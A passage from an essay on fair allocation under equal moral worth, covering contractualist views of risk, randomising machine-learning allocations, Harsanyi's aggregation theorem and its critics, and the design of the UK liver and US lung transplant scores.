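Rüger objects that the ex ante view gives too much importance to whether we can identify the victim. In his example, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes and makes us choose whether he shoots at the one box made of ordinary glass or at the other 25. If he shoots at the ordinary box, the person inside will die. If he shoots at the others, their thicker glass will stop the bullets, but debris will disfigure the people inside and lower their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If we can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, we should save her on both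 views. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected well-being is about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. On the ex ante view, we should then let the person in the ordinary box die. Rüger sees no reason why opaque boxes should change our decision, and argues that the view relies on the aggregation that contractualists reject.

Frick accepts something similar when only a very expensive test could identify the children whom a vaccine will not help. He thinks we may give the vaccine without testing, since there are justifiable limits on what we must spend to find out. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* raises another problem, that the ex ante view cannot explain why we should compensate the victims of risky but socially useful practices.

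The ex post view also has difficulties. For example, it seems to forbid air travel, because over enough flights somebody will almost certainly die. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* proposes a compromise that counts both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live with.

The ex ante view can also support a lottery in the hospital. Suppose we measure a patient's complaint by the chance of survival she loses by not being certain of treatment. If the patient with the better prognosis gets the treatment with probability p, he loses 0.6(1 − p) and the other patient loses 0.5p. The larger complaint is smallest when the two are equal, at p = 6/11, which gives a lottery weighted 6 to 5 in his favour. But if the hospital has to justify its rule before anyone knows their prognosis, the ex ante view favours always treating the patient with the better prognosis. A contractualist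 therefore also has to decide when the hospital owes its patients a justification.

### Randomising what software allocates

One hospital's rule affects only its own patients, but many organisations can use the same software. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that shared software can exclude the same people repeatedly. They report that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same vendor's hiring tools. Suppose four employers each interview 25 of the same 100 applicants. If they all rely on the same ranking, 75 applicants get no interview anywhere. If the applicants have equal claims and each employer draws lots separately, about 32 get none. If a vendor instead sold all four employers the same random ranking, 75 would still get none.

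Disadvantages can also accumulate over time. Poor access to health care may worsen a patient's prognosis, and a rule that favours good prognoses will then disadvantage her again. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk on AI alignment, likewise uses Broome's theory to argue for some randomness in AI decisions. It cites the scale at which these systems operate, the data they share, and algorithmic monoculture, in which many organisations depend on the same or similar systems.

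The argument about repeated exclusion is strongest for jobs, loans and benefits, where people can apply to several organisations. It is weaker for urgent treatment, because a patient who dies without it cannot apply elsewhere. Jain and colleagues would not randomise criminal verdicts, since a defendant's guilt doesn't depend on how she compares with others. They also don't think the inconsistency of human judges can replace a lottery, because human biases often concentrate bad decisions on the same groups.

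They also propose a partial lottery, which gives some places to the people with the highest scores and fills the rest by drawing lots among people near the cutoff. They tested it on Swiss data from 2003, where the goal was to give job-search help to people who would otherwise be unemployed for at least a year. When they selected the highest-scoring quarter, about 63% of them had stayed unemployed that long. Drawing lots for half the places lowered that share by 0.8 percentage points, or about eight people in every thousand selected.

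Jain and colleagues could reduce the loss further by training 11 versions of a model on different samples of the data and drawing lots only where the versions disagreed about who should get a place. For one type of model, this put about a third of the places into the lottery, and the loss was only 0.2 points. In a separate simulation with at least three decision-makers, a partial lottery lowered expected utility by 2% and reduced by more than 20% the share of people whom every decision-maker rejected.

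In medicine, even a small loss of this kind can mean more deaths. Fumagalli thinks that when lives are at stake, a clear difference in the strength of claims usually matters more than giving everyone a chance. Broome holds that fairness is particularly important in matters of life and death. Fumagalli adds that weighted lotteries may be harder to run than direct selection, because doctors have to know how much stronger one claim is, not just which is stronger.

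Jain and colleagues reply that the loss may be an illusion because predictions are uncertain, but this is only partly convincing. If 60% of patients with a score of 0.6 survive with treatment, and 50% of those with a score of 0.5 do, tossing a coin will save about 50 fewer lives over 1,000 choices than treating the patient with the higher score, however uncertain each patient's fate is. The loss disappears only if the difference in scores doesn't correspond to a real difference in survival, perhaps because the model was trained on too few similar patients.

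Their other reply is that anyone who thinks it fairer to give people a chance can count that fairness as part of the overall good. The hospital then has to decide how many lives it would give up for it. With chances of 0.6 and 0.5, a coin toss gives 1,000 people a chance they would not otherwise have, but saves 50 fewer lives on average. With chances of 0.51 and 0.49, it would save only 10 fewer, so a hospital could reasonably toss a coin when the chances are that close and still treat the patients with the better prognosis when the chances are 0.6 and 0.5.

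## Arguments that equal worth picks out one rule after all

The economist John Harsanyi published the best-known argument for utilitarianism in 1955. He believed that rational people who gave everyone's interests the same weight would have to add up utilities. Anyone who thinks tossing a coin between two equal patients is better than giving the treatment straight to one of them rejects a premise of his argument. R. M. Hare and Peter Singer reached much the same conclusion as Harsanyi by another route. Rawls and Dworkin also started from people's equal standing, but Rawls arrived at priority for the worst off and Dworkin at equal resources. All of these arguments rely on something besides equal worth.

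### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's theorem is about lotteries. A lottery here is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, so a treatment that works half the time is a lottery. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out three premises:

- Each person has a ranking of lotteries by how good they are for her, and it obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
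- The ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall obeys the same axioms.
- If two lotteries are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall. If one is better for someone and worse for nobody, it is better overall.

The third premise is the Pareto principle applied to people's prospects. The most important axiom is independence. If one lottery is better than another, then a 30% chance of the first is better than a 30% chance of the second, as long as the other 70% is the same in both cases. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* points out that another axiom, continuity, implies that no good is infinitely more valuable than any other. This alone rules out leximin, which never lets a gain to the better off outweigh a loss to the worst off.

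When a ranking obeys these axioms, we can give each outcome a number so that the better lottery always has the higher expected number. Economists call these numbers von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. To find them for one person, we can assign 0 to her worst outcome and 1 to her best. If an outcome in between is as good for her as a 60% chance of the best and a 40% chance of the worst, its utility is 0.6.

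Harsanyi concluded that overall value V is a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

V = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

Here every weight a is positive and b is a constant.

The proof starts from the Pareto principle, which implies that two lotteries are equally good overall if they give everyone the same expected utilities. Overall value therefore depends only on the list of expected utilities. If a coin toss decides which of two lotteries to run, each person's expected utility is halfway between what the two lotteries would give her. Overall value must also be halfway between, because the overall ranking obeys the same axioms as each person's ranking. Similar reasoning applies to uneven odds. The graph of a function that always behaves like this is a plane, so overall value is a weighted sum of people's expected utilities plus a constant.

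Comparing a certain outcome of (50, 50) with a coin toss between (20, 90) and (90, 20) shows which premises exclude the other rules. Suppose that the levels are also people's utilities. The toss gives each person an expected level of 55, so it is better for both and the Pareto principle favours it. A prioritarian with e at 1 who judges final outcomes prefers (50, 50), as does an egalitarian with L above about 0.07. Either could satisfy the Pareto principle by applying their formula to expected levels instead, but the overall ranking would then violate independence. Greaves notes that people who think inequality is bad in itself have a principled reason to reject the Pareto principle for prospects.

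### Where the equal weights come from

None of the three premises mentions equal worth. A rule that gave a higher caste double weight would satisfy them all, because the theorem allows any positive weights. We have to add anonymity to exclude such a rule, and that requires a common scale. The utilities derived from one person's ranking have no fixed unit. If we multiplied all her utilities by ten and divided her weight by ten, the formula would give the same verdicts, so it means nothing to say that two people's weights are equal until we know how their units of utility compare. Greaves accepts this criticism and agrees that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

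If we also assume anonymity and a common scale, the weights become equal and the result is the ordinary sum. The premises about risk therefore explain why we add utilities, and equal worth explains only why we weight them equally. This matters for AI because *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) cites Harsanyi to justify average utility as a target for training language models.

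Harsanyi thought we could find a common scale by imagining ourselves in other people's positions. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) argues that the same basic psychological laws govern everyone's preferences. If I had your biological inheritance and life history, I would presumably have your utilities too, so comparing my utility with yours amounts to comparing two lives I might have had. He admits that we often get these comparisons wrong, but says we cannot avoid them when we decide which friend most needs our time. In *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, Mongin and Pivato (2018) doubt that anyone can take on all the relevant features of Cleopatra or Shakespeare. Even if someone could, it is unclear who would be making the comparison.

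The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees about the probabilities. If two people both welcome a gamble only because each is sure of winning, their agreement is a poor reason to call the gamble better. Mongin and Pivato consider this a serious limitation, because in most real decisions people have to estimate the probabilities themselves.

### Whether the utilities measure wellbeing

Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that he had defended utilitarianism. Utilitarians add up wellbeing, whereas Harsanyi added up numbers that represent rankings of gambles. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, summarises the objection that expected utility theory starts from rankings of outcomes and gives only their order, while utilitarians need to know how much better one outcome is than another.

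This can change who gets the treatment in the running case. Suppose she and he are both cautious, so that a guaranteed wellbeing level of about 37 is as good for each of them as an even chance of 20 or 70. If all their rankings fit this pattern, their utilities are the logarithms of their wellbeing levels. Adding up their utilities then gives the prioritarian formula with e at 1, and *she* gets the treatment. So someone could accept every premise of the theorem, together with anonymity and a common scale, and still use a prioritarian formula for wellbeing.

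Rawls similarly objected that these utilities express people's attitudes to gambling, which he thought had no moral significance. Harsanyi replied that the attitudes reflect how much people care about the outcomes. He argued that if someone pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000, we can infer that the $1,000 is at least a thousand times as important to her as the $5. That is a reasonable explanation of some gambles, but she might also gamble because she enjoys taking risks, and we cannot tell from her choice alone which explanation is right.

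Greaves defends Harsanyi differently, arguing that before decision theory, words like "wellbeing" did not pick out one exact scale, so there was no independent quantity for Harsanyi to confuse with utility. He could choose a scale and then ask whether utilitarianism was true on it. Otsuka makes a similar choice when he measures benefits by the gambles a rational, self-interested person would accept. On that scale, the theorem supports adding up wellbeing. But if Greaves is right, part of the dispute between utilitarians and prioritarians is about which scale to use, which equal worth cannot settle.

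Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, try to answer Sen without declaring that utility is wellbeing. They imagine a classical utilitarian who adds up wellbeing when nothing is uncertain, and assume that her ranking can be extended to lotteries while meeting Harsanyi's conditions. They prove that the wellbeing numbers must then also work as von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, so anyone else who meets the conditions must maximise a weighted sum of wellbeing, though the weights may be unequal.

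This argument defends someone who is already a utilitarian against Sen's criticism. A prioritarian could make the same argument starting from a sum of g(w) instead of a sum of w, and would conclude that g(w) is the utility. The two starting points cannot both be right unless g is a straight line, so the argument gives the prioritarian no reason to switch. Fleurbaey and Mongin say they aim to answer Sen's criticism, not to establish utilitarianism.

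### Diamond's objection and fair chances

The economist Peter Diamond attacked the second premise. Suppose again that one treatment could raise either of two people from 20 to 30, and that (30, 20) and (20, 30) are equally good. A coin toss gives each outcome a 50% chance. By independence, we can replace (20, 30) in this lottery with the equally good (30, 20) without making the lottery better or worse. Both sides of the coin now lead to (30, 20), so tossing it is no better than giving the first person the treatment outright. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gave the second person a fair chance.

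In *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, Epstein and Segal (1992) work out what follows if we side with Diamond. They keep expected utility theory for individuals and the Pareto principle for prospects, but replace society's independence axiom with two other conditions. Under the first, which is weaker than independence, mixing two equally good lotteries in the proportions 1/3 and 2/3 is as good as mixing them in the proportions 2/3 and 1/3. Under the second, which contradicts independence, an even mixture of two equally good lotteries is better than either if some people are better off with one and some with the other. Epstein and Segal prove that overall value must then be a quadratic function of people's expected utilities, so it can include squares and products of those utilities.

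The simplest example, for two people with positive utilities, is a rule that multiplies their expected utilities. Giving the treatment to either person scores 30 × 20 = 600, while tossing a coin for it scores 25 × 25 = 625. In the running case, helping the worse-off person scores 2,100 and helping the better-off person scores 1,800. No lottery between them scores above 2,100, so the worse-off person gets the treatment outright. This rule treats the two people alike and ranks an option higher whenever it gives everyone better prospects, yet its rankings can differ from those of the utilitarian sum. Someone who rejects it has to defend independence as a requirement on society.

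Harsanyi did defend it. He held that officials who choose for others should, if anything, be *more* rational than people who choose for themselves. He also argued, as Epstein and Segal report, that giving moral value to deliberate randomisation would lead to highly counterintuitive policies. One difficulty is that if tossing a coin is better than giving her the treatment, it seems that we should toss again after she wins. Diamond's supporters can answer that the other person has now had a fair chance, so the situation has changed. But then a description of the outcome has to include how we reached it, which a list of final wellbeing levels leaves out.

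### Two veils of ignorance

In Harsanyi's other argument, we choose between societies without knowing who we will be. We assume that we have the same chance, 1/n, of occupying each of the n positions and then maximise our expected utility. This is the same as maximising average utility, because each person's utility gets a weight of 1/n. In the running case, the better-off person gets the treatment, because the expected level is 55 if they get it and 50 if the other person does.

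The equal chances have two possible justifications. One is the old principle that when we have no information, we should treat all possibilities as equally likely. The other, which Harsanyi gives in a footnote, is the moral principle that everyone's interests should have the same weight from the outset. Mongin and Pivato think this second justification defeats the purpose of assuming ignorance, which was to avoid assuming ethical principles directly. But they also find the first one weak. If we instead let each observer form her own probabilities, different observers will weight people differently, and the argument no longer leads to a single rule.

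Rawls also put people behind a veil of ignorance, but he did not let them assign probabilities without evidence. He thought they would follow maximin, which means choosing the society whose worst position is best. Harsanyi found this irrational. He imagined someone in New York who is offered a tedious, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago. She would have to fly to Chicago and might die in a crash, so under maximin she should stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is.

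Harsanyi also did not think people could do without probabilities. If someone can win $100 by betting either that a candidate will win or that he will lose, her choice shows which result she treats as at least as likely as the other. Someone who follows maximin behaves as if the worst possibility were almost certain.

The Chicago example, however, counts only against maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), Rawls insists that maximin as a standard of fairness is very different, and he offers reasons for it that do not depend on the rule for uncertainty.

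Harsanyi has another example that does concern fairness. Two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. The first is otherwise healthy, while the second has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer with the drug. Maximin favours the second patient, but Harsanyi thinks both utilitarians and common sense favour the first. This is a strong objection to using maximin in a hospital. It is weaker against Rawls, who meant his principle for judging a society's basic institutions, not for allocating particular goods.

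There are also rules in between. Lara Buchak accepts a version of the equal-chance assumption but lets people behind the veil give extra weight to the worse positions. Weithman, in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, argues that her assumptions are untenable. But if Buchak is right, people can agree that they have an equal chance of being anyone and still disagree about distribution because they disagree about how cautious to be. In the running case, the verdict again switches when the lower position counts twice as much as the higher one. Mongin and Pivato mention another compromise, which averages the lowest utility and the total. Here it produces a tie, because (30 + 100)/2 and (20 + 110)/2 are both 65.

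Nagel complained that Rawls's veil of ignorance is set up so that the number of people affected does not count. Even if people behind the veil would choose as Rawls expects, we still need to know why it is the right test of morality, since other constructions also treat everyone as equals. Nagel illustrates how little numbers count with a choice between making a thousand poor people somewhat better off and making two thousand middle-class people considerably better off, where Rawls's principle favours the thousand.

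The same objection applies to Harsanyi. If you had an equal chance of being any of Taurek's six people, you would want us to save the five. The numbers count here, but only because the design gives larger groups a larger share of the probability. Taurek could reject that design for the same reason he rejects adding up lives. *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* describes the result as a standoff, in which the argument for maximin is not compelling but simple addition is "merely one possible function among many".

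### Equal consideration and the separateness of persons

Hare thought he could derive a form of utilitarianism from the logic of moral language. When I say that someone ought to do something, I commit to saying the same about any exactly similar case, including one in which I am in another person's position. To judge honestly, I have to imagine having each affected person's preferences as fully as I have my own. Hare argued that I would then want each person's preferences satisfied as strongly as that person does. The conflict between people becomes a conflict among my own preferences, which I resolve by satisfying the strongest combination.

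In *Practical Ethics* (1979), Singer, who studied under Hare, starts from the equal consideration of interests, the principle that we should give the same weight to the similar interests of everyone our actions affect. If an action affects only two people, and one would lose more than the other would gain, it is better not to do it. Singer acknowledges that this can widen inequality. He imagines two earthquake victims and enough medical supplies to treat only one. The first has already lost a leg and may lose a toe from the other foot, and the second will lose a leg without treatment. Singer's principle favours treating the second victim, even though that person is already better off.

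In the running case, the principle favours the better-off person if the strength of an interest depends only on the size of the benefit, which is the added premise. A prioritarian can agree that similar interests deserve the same weight but deny that an interest in rising from 20 to 30 is similar to an interest in rising from 70 to 80. Singer himself presented the case for utilitarianism as persuasive but not conclusive.

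Rawls objects that utilitarians treat a whole society as if it were one person. Someone may sensibly accept a painful operation now for better health later, because the same person gets the benefit. But if he gets the treatment in the running case, his 20 units don't compensate her for staying at 20. Philosophers call the fact behind this objection the separateness of persons. It is a serious problem for Hare, who turns a conflict between people into a conflict within one mind.

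This argument does less damage to utilitarianism in general. Nagel observes that someone can believe that more of what is good is better than less without basing that belief on individual choice. He thinks the absence of compensation shows only that a principle of distribution, whichever it is, should apply between lives and not within them. Nobody compensates the better-off person if the worse-off person gets the treatment, either. Either choice leaves one of them with an uncompensated loss, so we need a further reason to decide who should bear it.

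Harsanyi says much the same about Rawls's appeal to Kant, who held that we should never treat people merely as means. Rawls thought we would treat a worse-off person this way if we gave a larger benefit to someone better off instead of a smaller benefit to him. Harsanyi answers that refusing someone a resource he had no prior right to is not using him. If it were, giving absolute priority to his trivial need would even more clearly treat the better-off person as a means.

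### Dworkin's equality of resources

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes standards of equal condition that stand on their own from those derived from equal status. Dworkin derives his from equal status. In two articles from 1981, he argued that a government that shows equal concern for its citizens must aim to equalize their resources, not their wellbeing.

Dworkin's model is an auction among shipwrecked survivors on an uninhabited island. They all get the same number of clamshells to bid for everything on the island. The auction continues until nobody would prefer anyone else's bundle of goods to her own. People with expensive tastes may end up less satisfied than others, but Dworkin does not consider this unfair, because the price of a good reflects what other people give up when someone takes it.

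Dworkin later stated the added premise openly. To the principle that every life matters equally, he added that each person has a special responsibility for what she makes of her own life. This second principle explains why society need not pay for expensive tastes. Someone who rejects it can show equal concern by trying to make people equally well off. A utilitarian can accept a good deal of personal responsibility and still give more resources to whoever would benefit most.

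An auction of external goods does not compensate a person for being born disabled, so Dworkin also imagines an insurance market. He sets compensation by asking what cover people would have bought if they had equal means and the same risk of disability. To apply this to the running case, suppose people are equally likely to end up in either position and can afford cover for only one of the two treatments. Those who want the highest expected wellbeing would insure the 20-unit benefit, whereas sufficiently cautious people would insure the 10-unit one. So Dworkin, like Harsanyi and Rawls, needs an assumption about how people respond to risk.

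### How far the added premises narrow the field

People can reject any of these added premises without denying that everyone matters equally. The table shows what remains open for someone who accepts them.

| Added premises | Rules that remain | Who gets the treatment in the running case |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility theory for individuals and society, the Pareto principle for prospects, and a common scale | The sum of utilities, which is utilitarian only if utility measures wellbeing | The better-off person if the levels are utilities, or the worse-off person if people are cautious enough |
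| An equal chance of being anyone, with expected utility theory | Average utility | The same as in the row above |
| A veil without probabilities, and choice by the worst position | Maximin, or leximin if we also break ties | The worse-off person, if we extend the rule from institutions to treatments |
| The strength of an interest depends only on the size of the benefit, and interests add up | Utilitarianism | The better-off person |
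| One person's gain cannot compensate another for a loss | Most rules, including utilitarianism when its defence doesn't rely on individual choice | Undecided |
| Special responsibility for one's own life, with hypothetical insurance | Equality of resources, with the details depending on what cover people would buy | Depends on how cautious the buyers are |

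## Organ allocation scores: what is measured and how the parts are weighted

Harsanyi added up utilities, Rawls looked at the worst social position and Dworkin divided resources. In his 1979 Tanner Lecture, Amartya Sen framed the disagreement as a question, "Equality of What?" He later argued that nearly every lasting theory of justice demands equality of something, so we learn little from a demand for equality until we know what to measure. Transplant services need an answer they can calculate, because each donated organ usually goes to only one of the many patients who could use it.

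Suppose one liver would suit four patients, and we know exactly how long each would live with and without it. The quality column gives each patient's health on a scale from 0 (no better than death) to 1 (full health). To keep the example simple, we assume the transplant doesn't change this rating.

| Patient | Age | Years left without the liver | Years left with it | Quality | Life-years gained | Life-years gained × quality |
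|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan | 62 | 0.5 | 6 | 0.9 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Beth | 50 | 1 | 15 | 0.6 | 14 | 8.4 |
| Carl | 45 | 2 | 13 | 0.9 | 11 | 9.9 |
| Dina | 22 | 3 | 12 | 0.9 | 9 | 8.1 |

Alan gets the liver if we go by need, measured by how soon a patient will die without it. Beth gets it if we go by life-years gained, and Carl if we adjust those years for quality. Dina gets it if we favour whoever has lived the fewest years so far. All four rules are consistent with the patients having equal moral worth.

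The rules reflect different ideas of what makes a claim strong. Someone who thinks that being close to death makes a person very badly off can defend allocating by need as a form of priority to the worse off. Allocating by life-years gained is closer to maximizing the utilitarian total. Counting the years already lived reflects the idea that people should have a fair chance at a long life, so it compares whole lives, as we did when we called Arneson's elderly Sam one of the best off.

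### Quality adjustment and disability

The last column of the table shows quality-adjusted life-years, or QALYs. Ten years in full health count as 10 QALYs, and ten years at a quality of 0.6 count as 6. Beth scores lower than Carl on this measure, although the liver would give her three more years than it would give him. Her lower quality rating could come from a spinal injury unrelated to her liver. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues mention that quality adjustment has the side effect of giving disabled people lower preference.

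The philosopher John Harris called it double jeopardy. Beth has already suffered an injury, and now the injury also keeps her from getting the liver. Sen had used a similar case against utilitarians. If a disabled man gets half as much utility from any given income as somebody else, he is already worse off, and a utilitarian would then give him the smaller income as well.

Peter Singer and several co-authors replied to Harris with a veil-of-ignorance argument. If you did not know whether you would be disabled, and you would rather have ten more years in good health than ten with a serious disability, you would have a reason to choose the rule that produces the most QALYs. So someone can defend QALYs without thinking disabled people matter less. But as with Harsanyi's veil, a more cautious person could choose a different rule.

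Another reply is that the quality ratings may be too low. Researchers often get them by asking members of the public to imagine a condition, but people who live with a disability tend to rate their own lives higher than others expect. If Beth's rating rose from 0.6 to 0.75, the liver would give her 10.5 QALYs, putting her ahead of Carl. With better ratings, fewer patients would rank behind others because of a permanent disability, but some still would under a rule that multiplies by quality.

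We could instead count every added year of life equally and use quality ratings only to compare treatments that improve health. Beth would then get the liver. But a decade of constant pain caused by the transplant would count as much as a decade without pain. A narrower rule could discount added years only for problems the treatment causes, not for disabilities the patient would have anyway. That seems a natural compromise, though it gives up the aim of maximizing health.

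### How the UK liver score works

Until 2018, the UK offered livers to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients by estimated need. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body responsible for organ donation, compared three ways of ranking patients nationally, which the British Liver Trust, a charity, calls need, utility and benefit. Under need, the sickest patients go first. Under utility, the liver goes to whoever would live longest after the operation, even if that person could have waited. Under benefit, it goes to whoever would gain the most time, calculated as predicted survival with a transplant minus predicted survival without one.

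Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, simulated all three on records of past patients. Benefit did best when they compared deaths on the waiting list and years patients lived. The resulting Transplant Benefit Score ranks most adults waiting for a liver from a donor who died after a brain injury. Such donors provide about half of all donated livers. Children and people whose livers have suddenly failed are on separate lists.

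When a liver becomes available, the software does the following for each patient:

1. It takes 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, by the count in *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*
2. It predicts how much of the next five years the patient would live through without a transplant.
3. It predicts how much of the same five years the patient would live through with this liver.
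4. It subtracts the first prediction from the second.

The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. In symbols, the score is

∫₀⁵ S₁(t) dt − ∫₀⁵ S₀(t) dt

where S₁(t) is the patient's chance of still being alive after t years with the transplant, and S₀(t) is the chance without it. Each integral gives the average time alive within the five years, so neither can exceed five years, or 1,826 days.

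This limit can reverse a ranking. Suppose a younger patient would live 4 years without a transplant and 40 with one, and an older patient would live 1 year without one and 12 with one.

| Years counted | Younger patient's gain | Older patient's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 |
| 15 | 11 | 11 |
| 20 | 16 | 11 |
| No limit | 36 | 11 |

The younger patient would gain more than three times as many years, but the five-year score puts the older patient first. Doubling the limit to ten years would not change the order. The score counts at most five years of a young person's future because its designers had no data for longer periods.

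A patient group warned about the limit in 2015, three years before the scheme began. It argued that the score would ignore most of the years a younger person loses by dying, and that "Younger patients have not yet had the chance to live their lives". The first argument is compatible with using benefit as the measure, but implies that five years is a poor approximation to it. The second is a reason to give younger patients some priority even if they gained no more years than older ones, which would require a different measure.

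### Errors in the score and its effect on age

The limit also made the score mostly a measure of need, although it was meant to measure benefit. About 85% of recipients survive for five years, so predicted survival with a transplant is about 4.5 years for most groups of patients. Narayanan and colleagues point out that subtracting predicted survival without a transplant from this nearly constant number ranks patients by their predicted survival without one.

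The software also used separate models for patients with and without liver cancer, based on different groups of people. As a result, adding cancer to an otherwise unchanged patient record raised the predicted survival without a transplant and so lowered the score, which Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) criticised in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. For most of the scheme's first three years, cancer patients rarely got livers through it. *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a 2020 committee paper from NHS Blood and Transplant, mentions concern about the number of offers to these patients. The agency updated the models in October 2022 but kept the five-year limit.

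Attia's group then compared scores by age, modelling them with the records of about 1,800 patients assessed in Edinburgh and synthetic data. The median score was 1,317 days for patients aged 60 or over and 706 days for those aged 25 to 49. Predicted survival with a transplant was almost the same, at 1,599 days for the older patients and 1,573 for the younger ones. Without a transplant, the median predictions were 263 and 861 days.

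If those predictions are right, the older patients did have the greater need. But standard measures of the severity of liver disease showed no difference between the two age groups, and the researchers warned that biases in the waiting-list data might have distorted the predictions. Better data could show whether a 60-year-old will die sooner than an equally ill 30-year-old. It could not fully settle the separate problem of the five-year limit, because whether the thirtieth year after a transplant should count is partly a moral question.

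The Edinburgh results suggest that younger patients could reach a score that made a liver offer likely, but many needed very severe disease to do so. Some older patients could reach it with disease too mild to qualify them for the waiting list. A liver specialist made a stronger claim to the Financial Times in 2023, saying that patients under 45 could never score high enough for priority, however ill they were.

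Counting more years would not necessarily favour the youngest adults. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compares patients with and without transplants over a period longer than five years. The gain was 4.93 years for people aged 18 to 29, 6.43 for those aged 30 to 49, 6.30 for those aged 50 to 69 and 3.67 for those aged 70 or over. This method also stops counting at a fixed point, which understates the gains of people who would live well beyond it. Still, the figures suggest that a longer limit would help people in their thirties and forties more reliably than people in their twenties.

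### Whether the scheme worked, and what will replace it

Allen and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years and that survival after a transplant did not fall. Later figures are more mixed. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, and that the figure has ranged from 6% to 12% in the years since. The UK also moved from regional to national sharing in 2018, so the score may not account for all of the early improvement.

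Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023) defend the score in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*. According to a reader's comment on Narayanan's essay, they stressed the fall in deaths and argued that young people with cancer often have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That may justify making some cancer patients wait, but it doesn't explain why younger patients *without* cancer should score so much lower. The score's defenders are right that any change would help some patients and harm others, but the same was true of the 2018 change.

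Death rates on the waiting list became roughly equal across age groups under the new scheme, but the gap in waiting times widened. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits* cites BBC figures showing that patients aged 26 to 39 used to wait 172 days on average, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. It gives the later gap between younger and older patients as 156 days in one place and over 200 in another. Whether the change counts as progress depends on whether the goal is equal risk of death or equal waiting times.

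Longer waits also do harm that a survival score leaves out. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations asked for quality of life to count and for years gained after the fifth to carry more weight. One patient, who received a liver at 39 after waiting more than three years, was too ill to work by the second year of the wait.

A formal review of the scheme finished in 2025. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to a draft from that September, describes several of the draft's recommendations. The draft proposed a simpler score based on need, which would add quality of life and other clinical factors to the existing measure of severity. It also said the score should not use age as an unadjusted variable, and that patients should be able to appeal. The proposed score would therefore lift the five-year limit and also stop using benefit as the main measure.

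Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, who had published criticism of the score, would lead the implementation with Lisa Mumford. The bulletin, for December 2025 and January 2026, gave no date for a new score. The charity had reason to press for speed, because the review had found that some changes agreed more than five years earlier were still not in place.

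The proposed score would use quality of life in the opposite way from QALYs. A patient whose itching prevents sleep would move up the list because her life is bad now. QALYs measure how good her life would be with the liver, so they favour her only if the transplant would relieve the itching. Beth's spinal injury lowers her QALYs, but it could raise her priority under a measure of need that included every cause of poor quality of life. If the measure included only symptoms of liver disease, the injury would make no difference.

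### The US lung score and its weights

Narayanan and colleagues argue that predictive scores favour utilitarian ethics because life-years are easy to calculate, while a committee would struggle to agree on a penalty for drinking, for example. They may be right about how institutions tend to behave, but a score can include other values if someone is willing to put numbers on them. The United States did this for lung allocation in March 2023.

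The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets US allocation policy, decided in 2018 to replace ranked classes of patients with points. OPTN (2024) explains that the aim was to remove the hard boundaries between classes, where a small difference could put one patient behind a whole group of others. Lungs were the first organ to change, and in summer 2024 the network was still consulting on a version for livers. The lung score has a maximum of 100 points.

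| Part of the score | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Risk of dying within a year without a transplant | 25 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 |
| Being under 18 when joining the list | 20 |
| Blood type, antibodies and height that make a match harder to find | 15 (5 each) |
| Having been a living organ donor | 5 |
| Distance and ease of transporting the lungs | 10 |

To help set the weights, the network asked patients, professionals and members of the public to compare goals two at a time and say which mattered more and by how much. Someone who thinks urgency matters twice as much as survival after a transplant, and survival twice as much as distance, would give the three goals weights in the ratio 4:2:1, or about 57%, 29% and 14%. The network's lung committee used the answers as a guide and settled the weights after simulating their effects. The new US lung score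 weights urgency and survival after a transplant equally, whereas the previous one gave urgency twice as much weight.

Small changes in the weights can change who gets a donor's lungs. Suppose two patients, Ruth and Omar, differ only in urgency and expected survival, each rated from 0 to 1. To score each patient, we multiply each rating by its weight and add the results.

| Patient | Urgency | Survival after transplant | Points with weights of 25 and 25 | Points with weights of 30 and 20 |
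|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.8 | 0.3 | 27.5 | 30 |
| Omar | 0.4 | 0.8 | 30 | 28 |

Omar comes first under the published weights, but moving five points from survival to urgency puts Ruth first. The order switches when the weight on urgency reaches about 27.8. Equal moral worth gives no reason to prefer either set of weights.

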